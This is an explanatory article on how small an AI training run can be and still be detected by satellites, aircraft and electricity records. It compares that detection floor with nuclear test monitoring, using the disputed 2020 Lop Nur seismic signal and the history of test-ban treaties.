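# How small can an AI training run be and still be detected?

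## What makes a training run visible

Artificial intelligence (AI) models like those behind chatbots consist largely of parameters, the numbers that determine what output a model produces for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts those parameters. For the largest models, one run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Governments have begun to regulate runs above a certain size, and researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap them. Enforcing either kind of rule requires a way to detect unreported runs. Monitors of nuclear tests face a similar problem, because they cannot confidently identify tests below a certain explosive yield. The detection floor for AI training is the smallest run or facility that a given set of methods would probably find. It depends on how much physical evidence a run produces outside the computers,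 and on whether monitors can distinguish that evidence from the effects of other electricity use.

Anyone can copy data and algorithms, so they leave very little to look for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes the case for watching computing power ("compute") instead. Its reasoning is that large-scale AI development needs physical equipment, which usually sits in big clusters and which outsiders can measure.

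During training the chips work in lockstep. They pass a batch of examples through the model, measure the error, calculate how each parameter should change to reduce it, and exchange the results over a fast network before starting the next batch. Each cycle takes about a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), and power is high while the chips calculate and lower while they communicate. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Modern AI data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, and TechSpot reported that one mapping project counts the units, and sometimes their fans, in satellite images.

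Sites vary enormously in scale. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 100 top-end chips fit in a 12-metre container, while 10,000 need a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle ranks first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a list by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such sites. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so an outside observer still has many months to see the construction before any training starts.

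A training run also leaves evidence because somebody has to buy the chips, ship them, power them and hire people to keep them running. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data, financial intelligence, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, along with satellite imagery, among the methods a government could use without the consent of the country it suspects. The spending on a large site is hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry estimates the capital cost of one Google data centre in Nebraska at $9.0 billion, or about $45,000 for computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. At that ratio, a cluster of 1,000 of these chips would cost about $45 million, an unremarkable order for a large company. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities also employ fewer people and have a lower public profile.

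### From chips to FLOP

Researchers state the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second, and it measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually express a cluster's speed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single H100, about 990 trillion (9.9 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents using 8-bit speeds, so its totals will differ from 16-bit totals for any chip that isn't also twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.

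Getting from a cluster to a run takes one multiplication. The European Commission (2025) sets it out in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × duration (seconds)

The peak speed of an H100-equivalent is always 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips achieve in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts it at only 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data to move through memory and for calculations that have to happen in order.

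A working assumption of 35% falls inside that range and is consistent with one public case. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues calculate that the run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 35% utilisation that would take 77 days, within the two to four months they describe as usual for leading models. Any utilisation between about 23% and 45% would also fit, so this is only a rough check. The Commission uses 50% in its worked examples. For a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, it arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, whereas 35% would give 4.6 × 10²³. That gap is as large as the 30% error margin the Commission allows developers when they estimate their own training compute.

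The estimates below assume 35% utilisation and roughly 1 kilowatt (kW) of power for each H100-equivalent, including cooling and all other equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | about 9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | about 11 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | about 33 days |
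| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | about 3 days |

The power column is approximate. It assumes 1 kW per H100, as Koopmanschap and Barten do, but other sources give different figures. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a worldwide stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents that needs over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kW each. The Omaha site has 237 MW of capacity for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kW each before cooling. Epoch AI adds 20% to 50% for cooling and other overheads, but also notes that average consumption is typically only 60% to 80% of capacity, so the two corrections roughly cancel.

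So 1 kW per H100-equivalent is a fair figure for 2026, but it will soon be too high. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 Omaha will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each. Scher and Thiergart's estimate that chip efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year gives a similar figure. A building that draws 10 MW in 2028 may therefore have more than twice the computing speed of one that draws 10 MW now.

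### A steady load instead of a blast

A nuclear explosion releases its energy at once, so the strength of the signal at a distant instrument reflects the whole yield. A training run spreads its energy use over weeks or months. A 10²⁵ FLOP run on 1,000 chips draws about 1 MW for 11 months and uses some 8 gigawatt-hours, about the energy of seven kilotons of TNT. A thermal camera or power meter registers only a steady 1 MW load throughout, and Koopmanschap and Barten observe that large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also run continuous loads at this scale. A utility's billing records show the total, but an investigator would need to know already which customer's bills to read.

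A detection floor in megawatts or chips can therefore be converted to FLOP only for a given duration. According to a published estimate, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. A 10 MW site runs about 10,000 chips, which produce 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days, 3 × 10²⁵ in 100 days and 1.1 × 10²⁶ in a year. A 5 MW site, which is below that floor, would do nearly twice as much training in a year as the 10 MW site does in 100 days. Most compute thresholds, the amounts of compute above which a law or proposed agreement imposes duties or a ban, are nonetheless totals in FLOP. Some proposals add a limit in FLOP/s, which is closer to what a sensor can measure.

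Erben and colleagues report a current belief that training is unlikely ever to take more than a year. That belief describes developers who want a product to sell, and someone training in secret might be willing to wait longer. But chips and training methods keep improving, so a model that took three years to train would probably be outdated by the time it was finished. A year therefore seems a reasonable, if soft, upper limit to use in the conversion. Duration also affects the total more than utilisation, the other unknown in the formula. Stretching a run from two months to a year multiplies the total by six, while raising utilisation from 20% to 60%, its whole range, multiplies it by three, from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 10,000 chips running for 100 days.

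### Finding, identifying and sizing

"Detecting" a training run can refer to any of three tasks. Finding means learning that a facility exists and where it is. Identifying means establishing that the facility trains AI models, rather than running finished ones for customers, mining cryptocurrency or smelting aluminium. Sizing means estimating how many FLOP the run uses.

Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others, as the Omaha entry shows. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts first find sites through news, satellite images and earlier research. They then study images, permits and company disclosures, and finally apply models that estimate power, compute and cost. For Omaha, this produced a location, a power capacity and an estimate of 199,000 H100-equivalents. It did not establish what the chips are used for, and Epoch marks even the site's user, Google DeepMind,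 as speculative. A 100-day training run on all the chips would reach about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the training total could be zero if the site only answers customers' queries.

Training runs are hard to identify from a distance because many other facilities also draw a flat, round-the-clock load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, and note that chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants have similar loads. An instrument closer to the chips can do better by detecting training's once-a-second cycle in the electricity supply, as the method developed by Kimpson and colleagues does. But the method responds to a regular rhythm in the power, and they acknowledge that other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

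An insider can estimate the size of a training run from information that no sensor supplies. The Commission's annex gives a second formula, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from) and then by six. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, about what 25 H100s would do in 100 days. An outside monitor has neither number and must work from chips or energy. Wasil and colleagues think that a reasonably accurate energy reading would give a rough FLOP estimate, though perhaps one good enough only to catch large violations. Erben and colleagues note that even with inside information, the two formulas can disagree by a factor of two.

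A monitor can also wrongly flag an innocent site. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sites or periods that a method flags. A claimed detection rate means little without it, because a method that flagged every building in a country would miss nothing. In simulated five-minute power recordings, Kimpson and colleagues' method caught at least 96% of training runs that operators had not tried to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate the method would flag an innocent data centre nearly three times a day. To judge a whole day of recordings, they use a lower rate of 0.1% for each run.

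The number of innocent sites a search must cover matters as much as the rate at which it wrongly flags them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. A method that wrongly flags 1% of sites would produce 3 to 13 false leads among them, few enough for inspectors to visit. At 100 kW, the power of a 100-chip cluster, the candidates include ordinary commercial customers, of which the United States alone has millions. Every million of those would yield 10,000 false leads, too many to visit.

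The number of candidates depends heavily on whether the operator has declared the facility. A declared facility is a data centre whose existence and location have been reported to a monitor, as a US executive order of 2023 required for clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. The monitor does not have to search for it, and may be able to put a meter on the supply cable, read records or send inspectors. The monitor has to find an undeclared facility among everything else that draws power, usually with distant instruments.

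However, an operator can truthfully declare a building while misreporting what runs there. Kimpson and colleagues study this case, in which an operator claims to be running finished models for users but is training a new one. The run's share of the site's power then matters too. A run on 10,000 chips would use the full capacity of a 10 MW building but account for about 1% of the load on a campus the size of New Carlisle.

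## The seismic precedent: the 2020 signal at Lop Nur

Nuclear test monitoring has had a detection floor for decades, and in 2026 governments argued publicly over a signal below it. At 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, seismic station PS23 in eastern Kazakhstan recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The station is about 720 km from Lop Nur, the site in western China where China tested nuclear weapons until 1996. It belongs to the International Monitoring System, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) operates to check compliance with a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The treaty has not entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not ratified it.

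### The accusation

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on that day in June 2020 (NPR, 2026). He said China was hiding its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large cavity to weaken its seismic signal. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, described the evidence, a magnitude 2.75 event in the data from PS23. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and said the data fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. He would not say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese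 nuclear test*.

Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. He could cite the timing to support the pretext claim, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) notes that DiNanno brought up this announcement immediately before making the allegation. Both governments had motives for their claims, so the independent seismologists' findings matter more here than either government's account.

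On the day of DiNanno's speech, Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said in a statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network could detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield, and had detected nothing consistent with a test on 22 June 2020. On 17 February he reported the two small events, and said that they were "far below" 500 tonnes and that the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. The two statements are consistent because the first concerned events that resembled a nuclear test, while the second concerned any event at all. Floyd also changed his wording, from "detecting" tests of 500 tonnes to "identifying" events consistent with them. The second wording is more accurate, since the network did detect something much smaller.

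NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces mainly compressional waves, whereas an earthquake slides one block of rock past another and usually produces stronger shear waves. The June 2020 signal had strong compressional waves relative to its shear waves, as an explosion would. But NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the observations come from a single good station, and that it could not locate the source precisely. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told NPR that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a nuclear test.

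The data do not settle what caused the second signal, 12 seconds after the first. In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, the second signal is the collapse of the cavity after the explosion, and the pair matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining. That explanation would favour the American account. An extract from the journal *Science* in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* lists a collapse as one possibility and ordinary earthquakes as another. The CTBTO's approximate coordinates for the two events are also nearly 60 km apart. Either the location errors run to tens of kilometres, or the two events happened in different places and a collapse cannot explain them.

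The seismologist Steven Gibbons noticed a further problem in the plot that the US government released. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes his observation that another signal, from a similar direction, arrives about 10 seconds before the one that US officials lined up with the first waves of known earthquakes. If these are the two events the CTBTO reported, the plot treats the later one as the explosion, but a collapse would have to come after the explosion. Gibbons had not published a conclusion when the post was written. The public evidence makes an explosion plausible but does not prove that it was a nuclear test.

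### From magnitude to yield

The strength of an explosion's signal indicates its total yield, with no need to know a duration as for a training run. Seismologists measure the strength as body-wave magnitude, written mb, from the amplitude of compressional waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The scale is logarithmic, and each whole unit means a tenfold increase in amplitude. A common relation for explosions in hard rock, with no cavity to muffle them, is:

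mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. A 1-kiloton test gives a magnitude of 4.45, and a 500-tonne test gives 4.2. To go from magnitude to yield, one solves for Y:

Y = 10^((mb − 4.45) / 0.75)

For a magnitude of 2.75 the exponent is −1.70 / 0.75, or about −2.27, which gives 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tonnes of TNT.

Published estimates are somewhat higher. SWP gives the State Department's figure as 10 tonnes, and Dando told NPR that the magnitude would correspond to perhaps tens of tonnes. The post at Lawyers, Guns & Money gives the administration's figure for an undecoupled test as 100 tons, but that figure is probably a mistake, because by the formula a test of that size would have had a magnitude of about 3.7.

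The formula is least trustworthy at the bottom of its range because it rests on much larger explosions. According to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian hazard group, ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. The formula converts these to roughly 4 to 540 kilotons, so the smallest was about 700 times larger than the yield it gives for the 2020 event. If magnitude rose by a full unit for every tenfold increase in yield below 1 kiloton, instead of by 0.75, a magnitude of 2.75 would mean 20 tonnes rather than 5.

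The magnitude of the disputed event is also uncertain. The US Geological Survey gave a magnitude of 4.1 to an earthquake that struck the wider region 80 minutes later, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The CTBTO's bulletin gives 3.87 for an event in the same minute, according to Kitov (2026), *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. If these are the same earthquake, the two agencies' estimates differed by 0.23 units, which for an explosion would mean a factor of two in yield.

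Decoupling adds the largest uncertainty. Liang draws on a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which advise the American government on technical questions. The strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In rock the Academies expected a factor of 20 to 40. Multiplying the undecoupled yield by these factors gives the size of test that could have produced the 2020 signal:

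| Basis for the estimate | No decoupling | Rock, factor 20 | Rock, factor 40 | Salt, factor 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above | 5 t | 110 t | 220 t | 380 t |
| State Department, as SWP reports it | 10 t | 200 t | 400 t | 700 t |
| Steeper slope below 1 kiloton | 20 t | 400 t | 800 t | 1,400 t |

China carried out its known tests at Lop Nur in granite and other rock, so the salt column probably doesn't apply, which leaves a range of 5 to 800 tonnes. Dando gave a similar range, from tens of tonnes without a cavity to hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton with one. Smaller decoupling factors are also possible, since Kitov cites chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities that achieved only 5 to 10. Those factors would turn the State Department's 10 tonnes into 50 to 100.

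The magnitude does not show whether China used a cavity. That part of the accusation rests on statements by US officials. Yeaw himself said it was "impossible" to tell the size of the explosion from the seismic data, according to a report in Jewish World Review.

Decoupling also raises the smallest yield that can be detected. If it weakens the signal by a factor of 20, a 10-kiloton test produces the same signal as an ordinary 500-tonne test. In practice, the largest test that could be hidden is probably smaller, because a bigger explosion needs a bigger cavity. Kitov thinks a test of about 1 kiloton could be hidden from seismometers, but he adds that vaporised rock can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. For this reason, the monitoring network includes stations that sample for radioactive material.

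### How a floor is made

The 500-tonne figure depends on the number and position of the instruments, the noise around them, and the rules for deciding that an event has happened.

Wind, traffic, ocean waves and distant earthquakes keep the ground moving, and a seismometer records all of this motion together. To pick out a signal, the CTBTO's data centre divides the average amplitude over a short window by the average over a longer one. When the ratio exceeds a preset value, the software registers an arrival. A lower value would catch weaker signals but would also register more noise as arrivals.

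A cluster of instruments, called an array, helps to separate a signal from noise. Adding the recordings together strengthens a signal that crosses all the instruments in a regular order, while random noise partly cancels. The ideal gain is the square root of the number of instruments, so 16 instruments can detect a signal a quarter as strong as one instrument can. By the magnitude formula, this lowers the smallest detectable yield about sixfold. Kitov notes that the real gain is smaller, partly because the signals never line up perfectly.

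One station can provide a rough location for a signal's source, but a confident location requires several. The full network is designed to have 50 primary seismic stations, with at least three within 20 degrees (about 2,200 km) of any point on the continents. Software searches for a single place and time that would explain the arrivals at different stations, and analysts then review the result. An event that is clear at one station but lost in noise at the others may not appear in the final bulletin.

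Kitov estimated the magnitude below which this process starts to miss events around Lop Nur. The number of earthquakes normally rises in a regular way as magnitude falls. In the CTBTO's bulletin, which lists more than 5,000 events there since 2003, the count drops below this trend at magnitudes under about 4.0. By the formula, magnitude 4.0 corresponds to an explosion of 250 tonnes, reasonably close to the official 500. The 2020 event, at 2.75, produced waves about 18 times weaker than an event at 4.0.

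Monitors can detect smaller explosions at sites where they have recorded earlier ones than at new sites. Two explosions at the same site send waves through the same rock, so their recordings look alike, and software can search for a weak signal by matching it against a recording of an earlier, stronger one. Kitov puts the improvement at a factor of ten. If that means one unit of magnitude, the limit in this region would fall from 250 tonnes to about 12. Liang quotes a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which put the limit at a few tonnes or less for sites with recordings of past tests.

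Kitov applied the matching method to the area around Lop Nur for 21 to 23 June 2020. It produced 30 candidate events, one of which was in the CTBTO's bulletin. Twenty occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, mostly in places with a history of activity, which suggested to him that they came from mining and other industrial work. He did not single out the 09:18 event. The candidates came from automatic processing and still need an analyst's review.

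These results also show that a lower detection floor would leave monitors with more events to investigate. Ten events a day would add up to more than 3,600 a year in one region, nearly all of them presumably innocent. A monitor would have to explain each one, or at least those near a suspect site, before it could accuse anyone.

Identifying an event generally takes a stronger signal than detecting it. On 27 February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared its waveforms at stations across central Asia with those of earlier earthquakes and historical nuclear tests, and found that it looked more like the earthquakes, which gave a fairly clear identification. The June 2020 event had a magnitude of only 2.75. Its waves were about 110 times weaker, too weak for a similar comparison at many stations, and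 its identification remains disputed.

Closer instruments would help, but China controls the ground where they would stand. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign-policy institute, writes that the State Department's 2020 report noted China's practice of blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors there. The treaty's mechanisms for resolving a disputed event are unavailable until the treaty enters into force.

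Satellite images have not settled the matter either. Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, told *Science* that two shafts at Lop Nur were "most likely" for tests that produce a nuclear yield. But SWP notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites. Some of that work may be for experiments the treaty allows, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

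Governments can also improve detection methods by setting off explosions of their own. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site, in an experiment aimed at detecting decoupled tests. The Energy Department said the data would help to validate scientific models and refine detection algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Such experiments are useful because the size and position of the explosion are known in advance, information that investigators lack for the June 2020 signal.

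### The 150-kiloton limit

In an earlier treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. By the formula above, a test at that limit produces a magnitude of about 6.1, which is easy to detect. Both sides knew where and when the other tested, but they disagreed about how big the tests were, and American critics accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

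Much of the dispute was about the constant in the magnitude formula. American seismologists had calibrated their estimates on tests in Nevada, where the hot rock beneath the site absorbs more of the waves' energy than the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet test therefore registered a larger magnitude than a Nevada test of the same yield. An uncorrected difference of 0.3 magnitude units would make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 380 kilotons. Seismologists knew about the effect but disagreed about how much to correct for it.

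The treaty stayed stalled in the US Senate during these arguments, as Michael Krepon recalls in a piece in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 each country let the other measure the yield of a test at its site. The treaty entered into force in 1990, 16 years after it was signed. SWP counts about 300 more underground tests by each side in those 16 years.

The 1974 treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons. The main risk under it was misjudging the size of a known explosion, which a calibrated measurement at the site could largely prevent. Under a total ban, monitors struggle with violations they may not recognise as violations. A compute threshold for AI can have either problem, depending on whether the monitor knows about the data centre.

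### Do tests below the floor matter?

The 1996 treaty sets no minimum yield because its negotiators did not want to leave a loophole. A group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) restated this "zero-yield" understanding after earlier reports of small tests. The network's detection floor is about 500 tonnes, so a smaller test would violate the treaty, but the network might well fail to prove it.

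Critics of the treaty regard this gap as a serious defect. According to SWP, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48, partly because a ban would be hard to verify in China and Russia. Defenders of arms control reply with a standard that Paul Nitze and other American officials set out in the 1980s for missile agreements. Under this standard, a treaty is verifiable enough if no party can commit a militarily significant violation without being caught in time for the others to respond. Small violations that don't change the military balance may go undetected.

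Whether the standard is met then depends on what weapon designers can learn from a small test. The National Academies' report, as Liang summarises it, gives a graded answer:

- Explosions under 100 tonnes could serve for safety tests and for developing low-yield fission weapons that do without boosting, the use of a little fusion fuel to raise the yield.
- Explosions between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help to improve implosion designs, validate some untested ones and prove compact weapons.

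The June 2020 signal could have come from an undecoupled explosion of 5 to 20 tonnes, which falls in the first of these categories, or from one of 200 to 400 tonnes in a cavity, which falls in the second. How much the test mattered would therefore depend on the decoupling factor, which no outsider knows.

Liang adds that if the test barely exceeded the threshold for a chain reaction, its uses would be even more limited. The post at Lawyers, Guns & Money suggests a benign explanation, that it was a safety test. Designers need to know that a warhead will not produce a nuclear yield if its conventional explosives go off by accident at one point, and the United States secretly ran such tests during a moratorium in the late 1950s. SWP objects that 200 to 400 tonnes would be unusually high for a safety test and thinks work on new warhead designs is more likely, but the objection holds only if the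 explosion was decoupled.

The value of a small test also depends on which country carries it out. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests and China 45, about half of them in the atmosphere. NPR reports that Chinese scientists would probably learn far more from each additional test than Americans would. SWP makes a similar point about computer simulations, which need data from real explosions for calibration. No single yield can therefore mark the threshold of military significance for every country.

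One undetected test might answer one question, but a programme to develop a new weapon would probably need several tests. According to the Academies, uncertainty about the amount of decoupling would present "a difficult technical challenge". A country that expected a factor of 40 and achieved 10 would produce a signal with four times the apparent yield it had planned for, and it would run that risk again with every further test. This is a reasonable argument that the detection floor deters more than its nominal value suggests. The argument is weaker for tests of a few tonnes, because their apparent yield would stay well below 500 tonnes even if the cavity failed completely.

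A suspected test can also do damage without being proven. SWP notes that the US moratorium on testing has a clause that would allow a return to testing if another state tests. An unverifiable accusation could therefore help end the restraint that the treaty was meant to secure, whether or not China tested in June 2020. The "militarily significant" standard leaves out this harm because it covers only what the violator gains.

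For AI training, the same two questions are how small a run can be detected and what a developer could achieve below that limit. The answers are less well established than they are for nuclear tests. No monitoring organisation publishes a FLOP equivalent of the 500-tonne figure, and the nearest substitute is the 10 MW estimate for satellites. Capability compute, the training compute needed to reach a stated dangerous capability at a given date, is the equivalent of the Academies' list of what a country can learn from tests at each yield.

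## A 10-megawatt data centre seen from above

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated in July 2026 that monitors could still find most data centres of 10 MW or more, with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, if the operators have not tried to hide them. They expect detection to become much harder below that size. The estimate relies mainly on satellites, because one country can photograph another from orbit without its permission. It rests on far less evidence than the CTBTO's 500-tonne figure, which can be checked against decades of recorded earthquakes and explosions.

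Smaller sites could still violate the strictest of the draft agreements compared, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents reach that total in about three days, 1,000 in about a month and 100 in about eleven months.

### Cooling equipment at three sizes

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat from a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres, or 5 kW per square metre of floor. The operator would normally remove the heat with evaporative cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. Such equipment is only economic above 5 to 10 MW, and the towers stand on the ground in tall groups. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A group of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would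 therefore look odd.

At 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead. These are long boxes on the roof or on a pad, with fans that blow outside air over coils. One or two large chillers can handle 1 MW. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices have the same boxes. The 12-metre container that holds 100 H100-equivalents needs only small outdoor condensers, shaped like those of ordinary air conditioners.

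| H100-equivalents | Usual outdoor cooling equipment | Share of US commercial buildings with related equipment | Per million buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Groups of cooling towers on the ground | 3% of those up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have a central chiller | 30,000 |
| 100 | Small condensers | 43% have packaged air conditioning | 430,000 |

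The first two rows show the same 3%, so the survey alone doesn't explain why a 10 MW site should be easy to recognise and a 1 MW site hard. The difference is in how the equipment looks. A small commercial building usually has a compact cooling tower on its roof, while a 10 MW site needs a tall group of towers on the ground. The survey figures don't separate the two, so they don't show how rare the groups on the ground are. They also leave out factories, many of which have their own cooling towers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that data centres may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and suggests cooling as the feature most likely to distinguish them.

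The 5 to 10 MW threshold below which cooling towers are uneconomical is better evidence. If it holds, a 3 MW data centre would have much the same outdoor equipment as a 1 MW one, and the distinctive sign would disappear below some size between 5 and 10 MW, regardless of the cameras or software used.

### Aircraft and electricity records

Koopmanschap and Barten judge at what size each method stops working if the operator doesn't try to hide. The table gives their judgements for three methods.

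| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | No cooperation |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to the airspace |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Help from the utility |

Only the satellite row has a test behind it. The other two are the researchers' reasoning from equipment and building statistics.

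Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and can view a building from the side, which is why they are rated slightly better at 1,000 chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but images taken from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. The photographers already knew where to fly, and nobody closed the airspace. A government running an undeclared site could refuse overflights, so aircraft are least useful for detecting sites in the states most able to build them.

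An investigator with a utility's records would look for customers whose consumption is high and hardly changes between day and night. A 10 MW site running this way uses about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, which is easy to see in the records. But other round-the-clock users look the same, and there are far more of them at 1 MW. The records can therefore narrow the list of possible sites but seldom show which one trains AI.

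Some sites never appear in these records. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes many announced data centres that would generate their own electricity. Many may never open. Fermi America says its Project Matador is under construction, but Cleanview found no noticeable building work in satellite images for months. If such projects become common, a monitor could no longer treat a missing utility account as suspicious. But a power plant is large enough for a satellite to photograph, and gas turbines in the United States need an air-quality permit.

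Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellite images and power records are independent, so a site missed in one may still show up in the other. That is probably right for a 10 MW site in an ordinary-looking warehouse, but it is less convincing at 1 MW. A hospital has both a rooftop chiller and a steady load, so an innocent building that looks like a data centre in satellite images is likely to look like one in power records too.

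### The test behind the 10 MW figure

The satellite estimate comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, a program that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data centre. In its test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest was a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that the program missed every facility below 10 MW in the sample. The sample must therefore have contained exactly four such facilities, with none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. In 100 days, a 3.2 MW site could do about 10²⁵ FLOP and a 10 MW site about 3 × 10²⁵.

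Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are invisible. A program that could recognise half of all sites below 10 MW would miss all four one time in 16. The perfect score for large sites is equally hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites in the test. If there were ten, a program that recognises only 75% of such sites would have about a 6% chance of finding them all. With 50 sites, a perfect score would suggest a true rate of about 95% or better.

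They do not report a false-alarm rate either, so the program may label many other large buildings with fans as data centres. For an arms-control monitor this is the more serious omission, because it can tolerate a few missed sites more easily than a list of suspects too long to check.

Like any test of this kind, Clymer's could only use data centres whose locations were already known. Sites become known because they are large, because companies announce them or because neighbours complain, and an undeclared site may meet none of these conditions. The detection rate is therefore probably higher for known sites than for unknown ones. A fairer test would run the program over a region first and then count how many of the data centres discovered later were already on its list, though it would still leave out sites that are never discovered.

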